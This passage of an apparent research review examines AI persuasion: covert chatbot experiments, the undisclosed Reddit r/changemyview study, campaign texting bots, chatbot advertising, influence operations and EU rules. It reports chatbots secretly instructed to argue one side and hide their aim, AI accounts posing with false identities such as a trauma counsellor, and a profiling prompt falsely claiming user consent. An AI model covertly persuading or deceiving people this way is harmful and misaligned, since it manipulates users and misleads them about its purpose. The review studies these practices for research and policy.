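Secrecy does not seem to explain why the hints were weak. In the third week, before the UBI experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms unless the user raised them, and steer web searches towards favourable studies. For the other half, it presented both sides.

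The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the UBI hints. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. People can therefore be persuaded covertly when they are already discussing the subject and the chatbot can argue at length.

This test also comes closer to measuring harm, because one of its questions was factual. People who had used the one-sided chatbot were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, and most of the later surveys still found a difference, up to eight weeks afterwards. It is debatable whether their beliefs became less accurate, since the researchers' balanced instructions described the evidence as mixed, but they had changed their minds after hearing only one side.

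### How far the result applies

Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it, so they expect the effects would be even smaller on an issue like abortion. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But people who know they are in a study and might see persuasive material may be more guarded than usual.

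A determined company could push harder by training a model to persuade, instead of only adding an instruction, or by letting it argue for longer. But users might notice. Even with the restrained version, people were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. They did not detectably use it less during the experiment.

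Every participant heard about the same policy, whether or not they could easily be persuaded on it, and no campaign or advertiser chose whom to reach. A campaign with a profile of each user could pick a different issue for each person and concentrate on undecided voters. The experiment did not test this form of microtargeting.

The result is also less reassuring about shopping than about politics, because people rarely ask a chatbot about basic income, while someone who asks which kettle to buy has already raised the subject and expects a recommendation. In the e-book experiment, where every conversation was about choosing a book, a covert sales instruction had a large effect.

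### Covert replies on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, the Reddit debating forum, do come to hear arguments. They don't come to hear them from software, which the forum's rules forbid unless the poster discloses it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. Their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply:

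- **Generic** replies used only the text of the person's post.
- For **personalised** replies, a language model first read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The model that wrote the reply received these guesses.
- **Community-aligned** replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum before.

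For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account posing as a person then posted the winning reply, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers counted a reply as successful if the original poster awarded it a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed view.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
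| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

In this experiment, which took place in a real setting, personalised messages did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. If the 478 posts were split evenly between the three kinds of reply, the interval for that difference runs from about 7 points worse with personalisation to about 10 points better. Detecting a true benefit of 1.2 points would take roughly 16,000 posts for each kind of reply. The generic replies were also partly personalised, because they answered the reasons each person had written down.

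### What the Reddit results leave open

The comparison with humans looks much more impressive, with AI replies succeeding at more than six times the human rate, but the researchers did not assign people at random to write replies. The human figure covers whatever members happened to post, including hasty comments, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The researchers report that the result held after they accounted for how quickly replies appeared, and that the personalised replies did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful human persuaders.

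A bigger problem is that the researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to because those posts were later deleted. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts make the AI look better than it was. Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut the success rate for personalised replies from 18% to about 8%, although some human comments also disappear with deleted posts.

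Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for bots, trolls or the forum's reward system. Some of the accounts the AI persuaded may have been bots. A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change, since people can award one for a single good point and nobody checked their views later.

The AI accounts also used false identities. In a public post that appears in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These false identities may have persuaded people more than the arguments did, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects because it had no group of replies that were required to be honest.

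*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments. The model found a claimed identity in 43% of them, a reference to the reader's identity in 46%, and at least one of the two in 67%. The 46% figure probably overstates personalisation, because the published examples include comments that only mention teenagers or American tourists. The archive doesn't show which comments were personalised, so nobody can check whether those comments claimed or referred to an identity more often.

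Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. This is a fair point about covert campaigns, but the deception also makes the experiment better evidence about dishonest accounts on a debating forum than about AI persuasion in general.

### The objections to the experiment

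Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

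The moderators also objected that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without asking it again. The instructions to the model that profiled users falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes these instructions. It also reports that the commission, whose advice was not binding, had recommended that the researchers inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

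The university at first defended publication, writing that the project gave important insights and that the risks were minimal. It also issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. After Reddit announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that they later apologised. The university says that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers are responsible.

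The moderators argued that researchers learned nothing new from the experiment, because OpenAI had already tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum. They overstated their case, since a test on old posts cannot show whether a reply changes its reader's mind. But the UBI experiment shows that researchers can get consent without revealing the subject of the persuasion. Its participants knew only that they might see persuasive information, and they could leave.

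The Reddit experiment clearly involved process harm, because invented witnesses gave people false reasons to trust an argument. It is unknown whether anyone ended up with worse beliefs. To test directly for regret on disclosure, the researchers could have told the people who awarded deltas that an AI had written the reply, then asked whether they still held their new view.

### How ordinary campaigns compare

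Trials of ordinary campaigning make the UBI result less surprising. In 2018, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who also worked on the UBI study, reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact and found that its effect on people's choices in general elections was close to zero. In a passage quoted by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), they write that early persuasion fades before the vote and that "any persuasion near election day fails reliably". Coppock and colleagues ran their own field experiment, with ads that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share in the targeted precincts.

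Velez and colleagues liken their 0.05-point shift to the effect of campaign ads on how much people like a candidate. They draw the comparison from 59 randomised experiments that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran during the 2016 presidential campaign. The ads had small effects regardless of who sent them or who saw them. That consistency is also discouraging for personalisation, which depends on people differing in what persuades them.

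*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested targeted ads directly in a much larger trial, with 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. The researchers removed all political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. For another group on Facebook, they removed only ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters. These ads made up 62% of the political ads that Facebook users in the comparison group saw.

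Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. For opinions of Donald Trump, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.024 standard deviations. Votes shifted slightly towards Trump in the group that lost only targeted ads, but the shift was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

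The trial is weaker evidence about persuasion than its size suggests. Campaigns showed most presidential ads to their own supporters, and 46% of those ads were for fundraising and only 26% for persuasion. The ads also ran late in a heavily covered election, when most people had already chosen a side.

An average can also hide an effect on a small group, such as the 2% of simulated users in whom the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this objection to the research on social media, and cites a large field experiment in which a campaign had no average effect but did affect turnout in particular groups. The Facebook trial could have missed such an effect despite its size.

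Small effects can still matter in a close race, as Hewitt and colleagues note about television advertising. A campaign has to buy each ad, whereas a company that already runs a popular chatbot could change its instructions for all users at almost no cost. If half of all voters used such a chatbot and it moved 1 in 100 of them from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point. But the UBI experiment could not distinguish a shift of that size from zero, and people's views on UBI are easier to change than their choice of president.

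## What campaigns, advertisers and covert operators are doing

During the 2026 US elections, dozens of campaigns let language models hold text conversations with voters. Companies bought ads next to chatbots' answers, and covert operators used models to run fake accounts. This activity is well documented, but there is very little evidence of its effects.

### Texting with voters

The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, worked with a company called Convos to text voters it considered undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 replied. The messages came from "a virtual assistant" that offered to answer questions about Taylor's record.

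Deseret News (2026) reported that Convos trained the assistant on the voting history and policy positions of the candidate, Taylor, and on election details that voters asked about. The campaign used voter data to choose whom to text, and any tailoring seems to have been based on what people typed.

Taylor won by a large margin, but she might have won by as much without the texts. To find out, the group would have had to randomly leave some undecided voters off the list and compare them with the rest, but it has not reported doing so.

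The reply rate of about 0.9% matches the share of people who accepted a dollar to talk to a chatbot in the test by Chen and colleagues. If each of the 10,000 conversations had the 5-point effect that Chen's team measured some weeks later, the assistant would have won about 500 votes.

The first text may have mattered more than the conversations. In a study of the 2018 midterms, ordinary campaign texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. At that rate, 1.1 million texts would bring out about 2,750 extra voters, some of whom would vote for Taylor's opponent.

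Other companies report similar numbers. Vector Political told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, 2026). It said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Those rates imply that 0.5–2% of recipients exchange ten or more texts, which is consistent with the number of conversations it reported. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions a campaign that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted.

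These figures come from campaigns and the companies that sell to them, and measure replies rather than votes. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty more by July 2026. Some critics of AI also signed up. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters.

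The conversations also produce data. Convos tells campaigns which questions and frustrations come up most often, and NPR reports that the bots learn what each voter wants from a representative. According to *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), the data from this election will help companies aim future ads at very narrow audiences. A voter's stated worries may be a better basis for tailoring messages than her age or party, but campaigns can collect them only from the few people who reply.

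Some Republican campaigns try out messages on simulated voters before using them. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Aaru, a company that uses AI agents to imitate the voters of an area and predict how they will respond to an ad. This could partly make up for the lack of testing on newly written messages, if the simulated voters react like real ones. In the tests by Han and colleagues, scores for simulated and real people were only moderately correlated.

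### AI-made campaign material

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) uses software to estimate how much AI-made text and imagery appeared in the websites, X posts and archived campaign emails of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly over the period, and campaigns that used it often did not disclose it. Challengers produced more of it than incumbents did.

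The article is inconsistent about whether state laws on deceptive AI content have an effect. Its abstract reports no measurable difference between candidates in states with and without such laws, but its introduction reports modestly less AI content in federal races in states that have them.

Detection software makes mistakes, and the researchers had to leave out texts too short for it to classify. The study also provides little evidence about microtargeting, because every visitor to a candidate's website usually sees the same page. A campaign that tailors its appeals would do so in text messages and private chats, which the researchers did not collect.

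Video ads attracted more money and attention. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it by Republicans. In one of these ads, the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed an AI version of James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, reading out his own old social media posts. The ad carried no disclosure, and Talarico won.

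Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads. These losses are weak evidence about whether the ads worked, because the party might have lost by more without them. They are even weaker evidence about personalisation, since a campaign usually shows the same video to a large audience.

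### Influencing what chatbots say about candidates

Voters also ask chatbots about politics without prompting from a campaign. Cameron Hickey, who runs the National Conference on Citizenship, estimates that 25% of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor of Los Angeles. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than City Council member Nithya Raman. The advice was personalised, but it served a goal the voter had set herself.

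Campaigns now try to influence the web pages that chatbots consult, a practice consultants call generative engine optimisation. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes a proposal to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. A firm called Visigent offered to create hundreds of policy pages designed for AI systems, buy placements on sites that chatbots already cite, and post on Reddit. It would then keep changing this material until the chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. The proposal does not show whether the campaign bought the service.

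Much of this work is harmless or even useful. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research which found that chatbots kept citing the website of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator, because its pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) reports that chatbots constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements, though only one of the four candidates for governor that its speakers tracked had submitted a statement. Higher Ground Labs invests in technology for progressive campaigns, so it has an interest in persuading them that chatbot citations matter.

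Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *VoteGEO-Bench*, tested how much a campaign could gain by rewriting web pages to influence an AI's answers. They took pages from the 2024 US presidential election and a 2026 Japanese election, had a language model rewrite one page at a time, and measured how much more the AI's answer mentioned a chosen candidate or party. Rewriting often increased these mentions when the rewriting model was told whom to promote. Reorganising a page or sharpening its argument helped more than adding quotations and statistics.

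When the researchers told the AI that the user was a Democrat or a Republican, the prominence of a party in its answers changed by up to 11.6 percentage points, more than it did when a single web page was rewritten. A chatbot that adapts to its user might therefore affect what she reads about an election more than a campaign's rewritten page does, although a campaign can rewrite many pages. The prominence measure counts every mention of a party, including critical ones, and no real voters read the answers.

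### Advertising around chatbots' answers

Qiu and Mei collected the official advertising policies of the main AI services as of May 2026:

| Service | Where ads appear | What selects them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below the answer, for users of the Free and Go plans | Mainly the current conversation; personalised ads may also use past chats and earlier responses to ads |
| Google's AI Overviews | Above, below or, in some countries, inside the AI-written summary | Google's existing ad auctions and data |
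| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | The whole conversation in that session |
| Meta AI | No paid ads in the chat disclosed | Conversations may affect which ads people see on Meta's other services |
| Claude | None | Not applicable |

OpenAI sells ChatGPT ads in what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a simple version, the system multiplies each advertiser's bid by a score for how well the ad fits the conversation, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose someone asks how to make tea at work. A kettle company bids £2 per click and gets a relevance score of 0.9, while a bank bids £3 and gets 0.4. The kettle company wins by 1.8 to 1.2 and pays about £1.33 per click.

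This kind of auction favours ads that are relevant to what a person is talking about, but a relevant ad can still be bad for her. For example, a payday lender's ad is very relevant to someone who asks a chatbot about unpaid bills. Whether she sees it depends on the chatbot company's rules about which products it will advertise.

OpenAI states that it labels ads clearly, separates them from ChatGPT's response and does not let them influence its answers. This separation is meant to protect the answers, but it doesn't stop OpenAI from using private information to choose the ads. Meta's policy makes the connection between a conversation and an ad even harder to notice. A man who asks Meta AI to help him plan a camping trip could later see a tent ad on Instagram and not know why.

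Qiu and Mei found no public documentation of a service that sells space inside the text a model writes, though researchers have designed auctions for such space. Ads shown outside a model's answer are more like the plain listings in the e-book experiment than like its covert sales pitches.

Companies have a financial reason to go further. Qiu and Mei cite an analysis of 973 online shops in which visitors from ChatGPT's unpaid links bought more often, and brought in more revenue per visit, than visitors from paid social media ads. People who ask a chatbot about a product may already have decided to buy one, so this difference doesn't show that ChatGPT persuaded them.

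Large platforms also use AI to write ordinary ads. In 2025, Meta researchers reported on a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 Facebook advertisers. Some advertisers got suggested wording from a model that Meta had trained on records of which ads people clicked, and others got it from a model without that training. The model trained on click records raised the share of viewers who clicked by 6.7%. It did not write a separate ad for each viewer, so the gain came from learning what works on people in general. The click rate also doesn't measure whether buyers were glad of their purchases.

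### Covert operations

The clearest sign that a covert operator planned to persuade individuals comes from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents about its system for running realistic fake accounts and tailoring propaganda to its audience. According to the documents, the company had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy disputed the account.

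The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do and whom it had collected data on, but they do not show that any of those Americans received a tailored message or changed their minds because of one. Like Cambridge Analytica, GoLaxy had clients to impress and so had reason to exaggerate what its profiles could do.

Most of the operations that AI companies have caught failed. OpenAI's first report on such operations, from 2024, covered five that had used its models. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

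That scale suits operations that try to reach the public, but it could miss a successful attempt to influence a few chosen people. If an operator wrote privately to a hundred congressional staff members and persuaded ten of them, the operation would get a low score because its messages hadn't spread.

A chatbot's owner, or an employee with access to its instructions, can use the chatbot itself to spread a political message, without needing fake accounts. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about other subjects, including a baseball player's pay. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions and to have staff monitor Grok's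 answers around the clock.

The episode shows how quickly one change can put a political message in front of people who hadn't asked about it. Nobody measured whether the message persuaded them, and it was so clumsy that it probably made many of them suspicious. Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and had nothing to do with their questions. A chatbot that mentioned politics only in private conversations about related subjects would be much harder to catch. The chatbot in the eight-week trial worked this way and aroused little suspicion, but it also hardly changed opinions.

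### Why so little effect has been visible

Language models beat expert persuaders in experiments, but it is hard to point to an election or public debate they have changed. Tadepalli argues that experiments are "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to pay attention to a long conversation, may not hold their views strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. In ordinary life, most people ignore the message.

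Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers persuading people the "easy" part and getting their attention the hard part. The reply rates to campaign texts support this view, as does the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, which very few of the invited voters joined even though it paid them.

Tadepalli also looks for AI's influence in the midterm results. Republicans bought most of the AI ads, so if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have outperformed their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

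This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but little evidence either way about a small one. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, so a half-point gain from AI would be undetectable within a four-point error. Polls taken after an ad has run also include its effect. And the test involves video ads, while the experiments Tadepalli contrasts with the midterms mostly used conversations.

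Linch doubts that current models are as persuasive as the experiments suggest. His best guess is that they fall between an average person and an average professional, such as a salesperson or a diplomat. He gives more weight to the small effects he sees in the world than to results from what he calls "quite contrived set-ups", though he also thinks experiments may not bring out the models' full ability.

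This disagreement is partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes winning attention and building relationships, so by his definition a model that argues very well but cannot get anyone to listen is a mediocre persuader. Tadepalli and Simon treat getting attention as a separate problem, so all three could accept the same facts about current models and still disagree about how persuasive those models are.

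If getting people's attention is the main obstacle to persuasion, the danger comes from whoever already has it, such as the owner of a popular chatbot. If models also lack other skills, such as building trust over months, that owner has less power for now. Even an owner with many regular users faces the obstacle seen in the eight-week trial, where people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to persuade them.

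The best reply to all three is that nobody is looking where the persuasion happens. Tailored messages arrive in private, and recipients cannot see what others received. NPR reports that campaigns using AI to text voters avoid publicity, partly because they don't want to share their methods. If the Wisconsin assistant won 500 votes among 1.1 million people, no opinion poll could have detected it.

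This reply is a good reason not to conclude that the effect is zero, but a poor reason to believe it is large. If AI conversations regularly shifted support by ten points among voters who received a text, campaigns would see the change in their own polling, and the companies selling the service would have a strong reason to advertise it. Instead, they advertise the number of conversations. The reply is stronger for commercial persuasion, where the seller can measure its success exactly and doesn't need to tell anyone.

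### Who could find out

The data that would settle much of this already exist, but mostly in private hands:

| Data | Who holds them | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of voters who received texts, and the conversations that followed | Campaigns and texting companies | Whether the conversations changed turnout or votes |
| A chatbot's hidden instructions and every change to them | AI companies and businesses that use their models | Whether a chatbot was promoting a person, product or idea |
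| Which ad each user saw, what selected it and what the user then bought | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Whether people in difficulty saw more harmful offers |
| Messages from fake accounts, with their recipients | Social networks and AI companies | Whether operators wrote differently to different people |

To measure persuasion, a campaign needs both records and a randomly chosen group that it doesn't text, because people who answer its texts differ from people who ignore them. If Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of its list, it could have used public voting records to compare turnout in the two halves, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.27 percentage points.

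Votes are secret, so campaigns need surveys to measure changes in vote choice. If fewer than 1% of people reply to the campaign, surveying the whole list would miss any effect on them because nearly everyone in the average would be unaffected. A campaign could randomly give half of the people who reply a persuasive assistant and the other half an assistant that only explains how to vote. With 10,000 people, a survey that everyone answered could detect a difference of about 3 points in vote choice. If only a fifth answered, the difference would have to be about 6 points. The campaign could also test whether personalisation adds anything by giving some people a persuasive assistant with access to their voter profiles, but that effect is probably too small to detect with so few people.

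Companies that sell ads already run randomised tests of this kind to find out what increases sales. They could use the same tests to measure whether customers later returned the product, complained or fell into debt. Outside researchers would need to read very private conversations to check the results themselves, so a company could reasonably refuse to hand over transcripts. It has less excuse for withholding totals, such as how often its system showed loan ads to people who had just described money problems.

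## Whether warnings, labels and laws protect people

The mildest protection against persuasion is to tell people about it and let them judge it for themselves. Laws go further by banning some techniques or restricting the data they use. Several of these laws took effect only in 2025 and 2026, so there is more evidence about warnings than about bans.

### Warnings on ads matched to personality

Carrella and colleagues tested a warning on political ads that matched the reader's personality. They took 1,552 ads that ran on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021, and used a language model to estimate whether each would appeal more to people high or low in openness. They recruited people from the top and bottom 30% of openness scores and showed each person 15 ads. Five did not match the person's personality, five did, and five matched and carried a pop-up warning.

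In the second and third studies, the pop-up began: "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you". It added that this was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. Participants rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5:

| Study | People | Advantage of matched ads | Reduction from the pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
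| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

On average, the pop-up removed about 0.04 points of a 0.18-point advantage, or a little under a quarter. The reduction was statistically significant only in the last study. The researchers call all three reductions negligible because they are very likely smaller than 0.126 points. But 0.126 is more than half of the advantage in every study, so a pop-up could remove half of the advantage and still count as negligible. The studies show that the warning leaves most of the advantage in place, though it may help slightly.

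One reason may be that the pop-up gave readers no grounds for changing their minds. If an ad for flood defences uses adventurous language to please an adventurous reader, knowing this doesn't help her judge whether the defences are a good idea. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some readers may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the ad suited them. Participants also knew that the personality data came from surveys they had filled in, so they had less reason to feel spied on than someone whose browsing had been tracked.

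A warning may not undo an influence, even if people believe the warning. Carrella and colleagues compare their result with misinformation research showing that a false claim continues to affect people's reasoning after they have accepted a correction.

### Warnings and labels on chatbots

Warnings about chatbots have worked better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short text explaining that language models can serve purposes other than giving accurate information, that someone can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. Both models usually argued against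 the participant's view.

The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), but "about half" is a generous summary. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved 8.42 points on average, and the warning reduced the change by 2.06 points, which would be about a quarter. The two figures differ because they weight the experiments differently, and a small drop in points is a large percentage when the AI had little effect to begin with.

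Warning people which side the AI would argue for worked no better than the general warning. In the second experiment, the two warnings reduced the change in opinion by 3.5 and 3.2 points.

A warning could also do harm by making people doubt good information. Orchinik and Rand found that trust in generative AI as a whole fell by 0.83 points, which was not statistically significant (the interval ran from a drop of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69). They did not test whether people became less willing to believe accurate claims. They found no detectable difference in the warning's effect across topics and styles of argument, including an AI told to use facts and one told to appeal to emotion. The warning may make people harder to persuade, whatever the quality of the argument.

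Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure in July 2026. They had 1,500 British adults talk to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent label in the EU's official design marking the content as AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including which policy to promote and the order to conceal its goal.

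| Disclosure | Average move towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed because 98–99% of participants realised they were talking to an AI even without it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels also failed for written messages, which moved people 9.74 points on average whether they were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human or left unlabelled. A label that reveals a motive does not always work either. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, "Sponsored" labels did not clearly reduce sales of the promoted books.

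The pop-up on political ads may have had so little effect because people already know that ads are meant to persuade them. Many people expect a chatbot to be neutral, however, so learning that it was instructed to promote something gives them a reason to discount what it says.

The experiments probably overstate how well such disclosures would work in ordinary life. Participants gave their opinions right after reading that an AI might manipulate them, and some may have understated how much their views changed to avoid looking gullible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the effect to weaken as people get used to the notice. Disclosure also depends on the sender's honesty, since a campaign that hides its instructions from voters could also write a false disclosure.

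### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act requires the kind of label that made no difference in these experiments. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. It does not require them to reveal what the AI has been instructed to promote.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some forms of persuasion since 2 February 2025. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. Another covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The company does not have to intend the harm.

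The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission reads these conditions. Economic vulnerability can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability of this kind, because anyone can be lonely. However, a system that uses manipulative techniques on lonely people could break the other part of the ban. It is manipulative to secretly read a shopper's emotions and use them to offer her higher prices when she is most likely to buy, but personalising an ad to someone's preferences is not manipulative in itself.

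Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies only if the harm is significant for each person affected. If a chatbot steered a million shoppers to a product that cost €3 more than an equally good one, they would lose €3 million in total, but no shopper would lose enough for Article 5 to apply. Consumer law might still apply, since it has no such threshold.

Political persuasion is even harder to fit into this test, because it is difficult to show that a vote harmed the person who cast it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that profiling voters could affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

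Enforcement of the EU's AI Act began only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside very large platforms. National authorities supervise most others, which would normally include a campaign's chatbot built on another company's model. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the maximum fine for breaking Article 5 as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

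There is little evidence yet of how authorities will apply the ban. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), completed that May, member states said they had too few real cases to judge whether the list of banned practices was adequate, and some had not finished choosing their enforcement authorities. The Commission also considered a suggestion to ban AI-generated personas in political messaging, but concluded that the practice did not appear to meet the threshold. The AI Act's new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concern sexual images.

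### Personal data in European political ads

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) restricts the use of personal data in online political advertising, whether or not anyone can show that an ad caused harm. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, an advertiser may use personal data to target people only if it collected the data from them and they gave explicit, separate consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation also forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, and targeting people who are more than a year below voting age.

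These conditions would rule out most past political microtargeting, including Cambridge Analytica's profiles and American campaigns' use of data from brokers. Pulse Z, a European journalism project, concludes that building a legal database of potential voters has become nearly impossible.

The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, two days after the Commission published guidance on it (Agence Europe, *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force*). By then, the largest advertising platforms had decided to leave the market. Google announced in late 2024 that it would withdraw from EU political advertising, and Meta announced that it would stop carrying political and issue ads there from October 2025, citing legal uncertainty and "operational challenges" (*Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, on Kris Yotam's wiki).

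Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was an early example of campaigning without these ads. The civil-liberties group Liberties monitored it for the Commission. Its report *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) examines how political influence shifted across Meta's services, TikTok and YouTube after the platforms suspended political ads. An earlier Liberties brief covered how well platforms enforced their bans and new ways of mobilising supporters and collecting their data. A campaign that cannot buy targeted ads has more reason to collect people's details directly, and with their consent it could then send each of them a different message.

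The regulation probably does more to protect privacy than to limit persuasion. In the large British experiments, giving a chatbot personal data made conversations less than half a point more persuasive, so removing the data would leave nearly all of the effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the regulation does not govern chatbots, but they would borrow a different part of it, the duty to tell people who paid for a message and why they received it.

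### Rules in the United States

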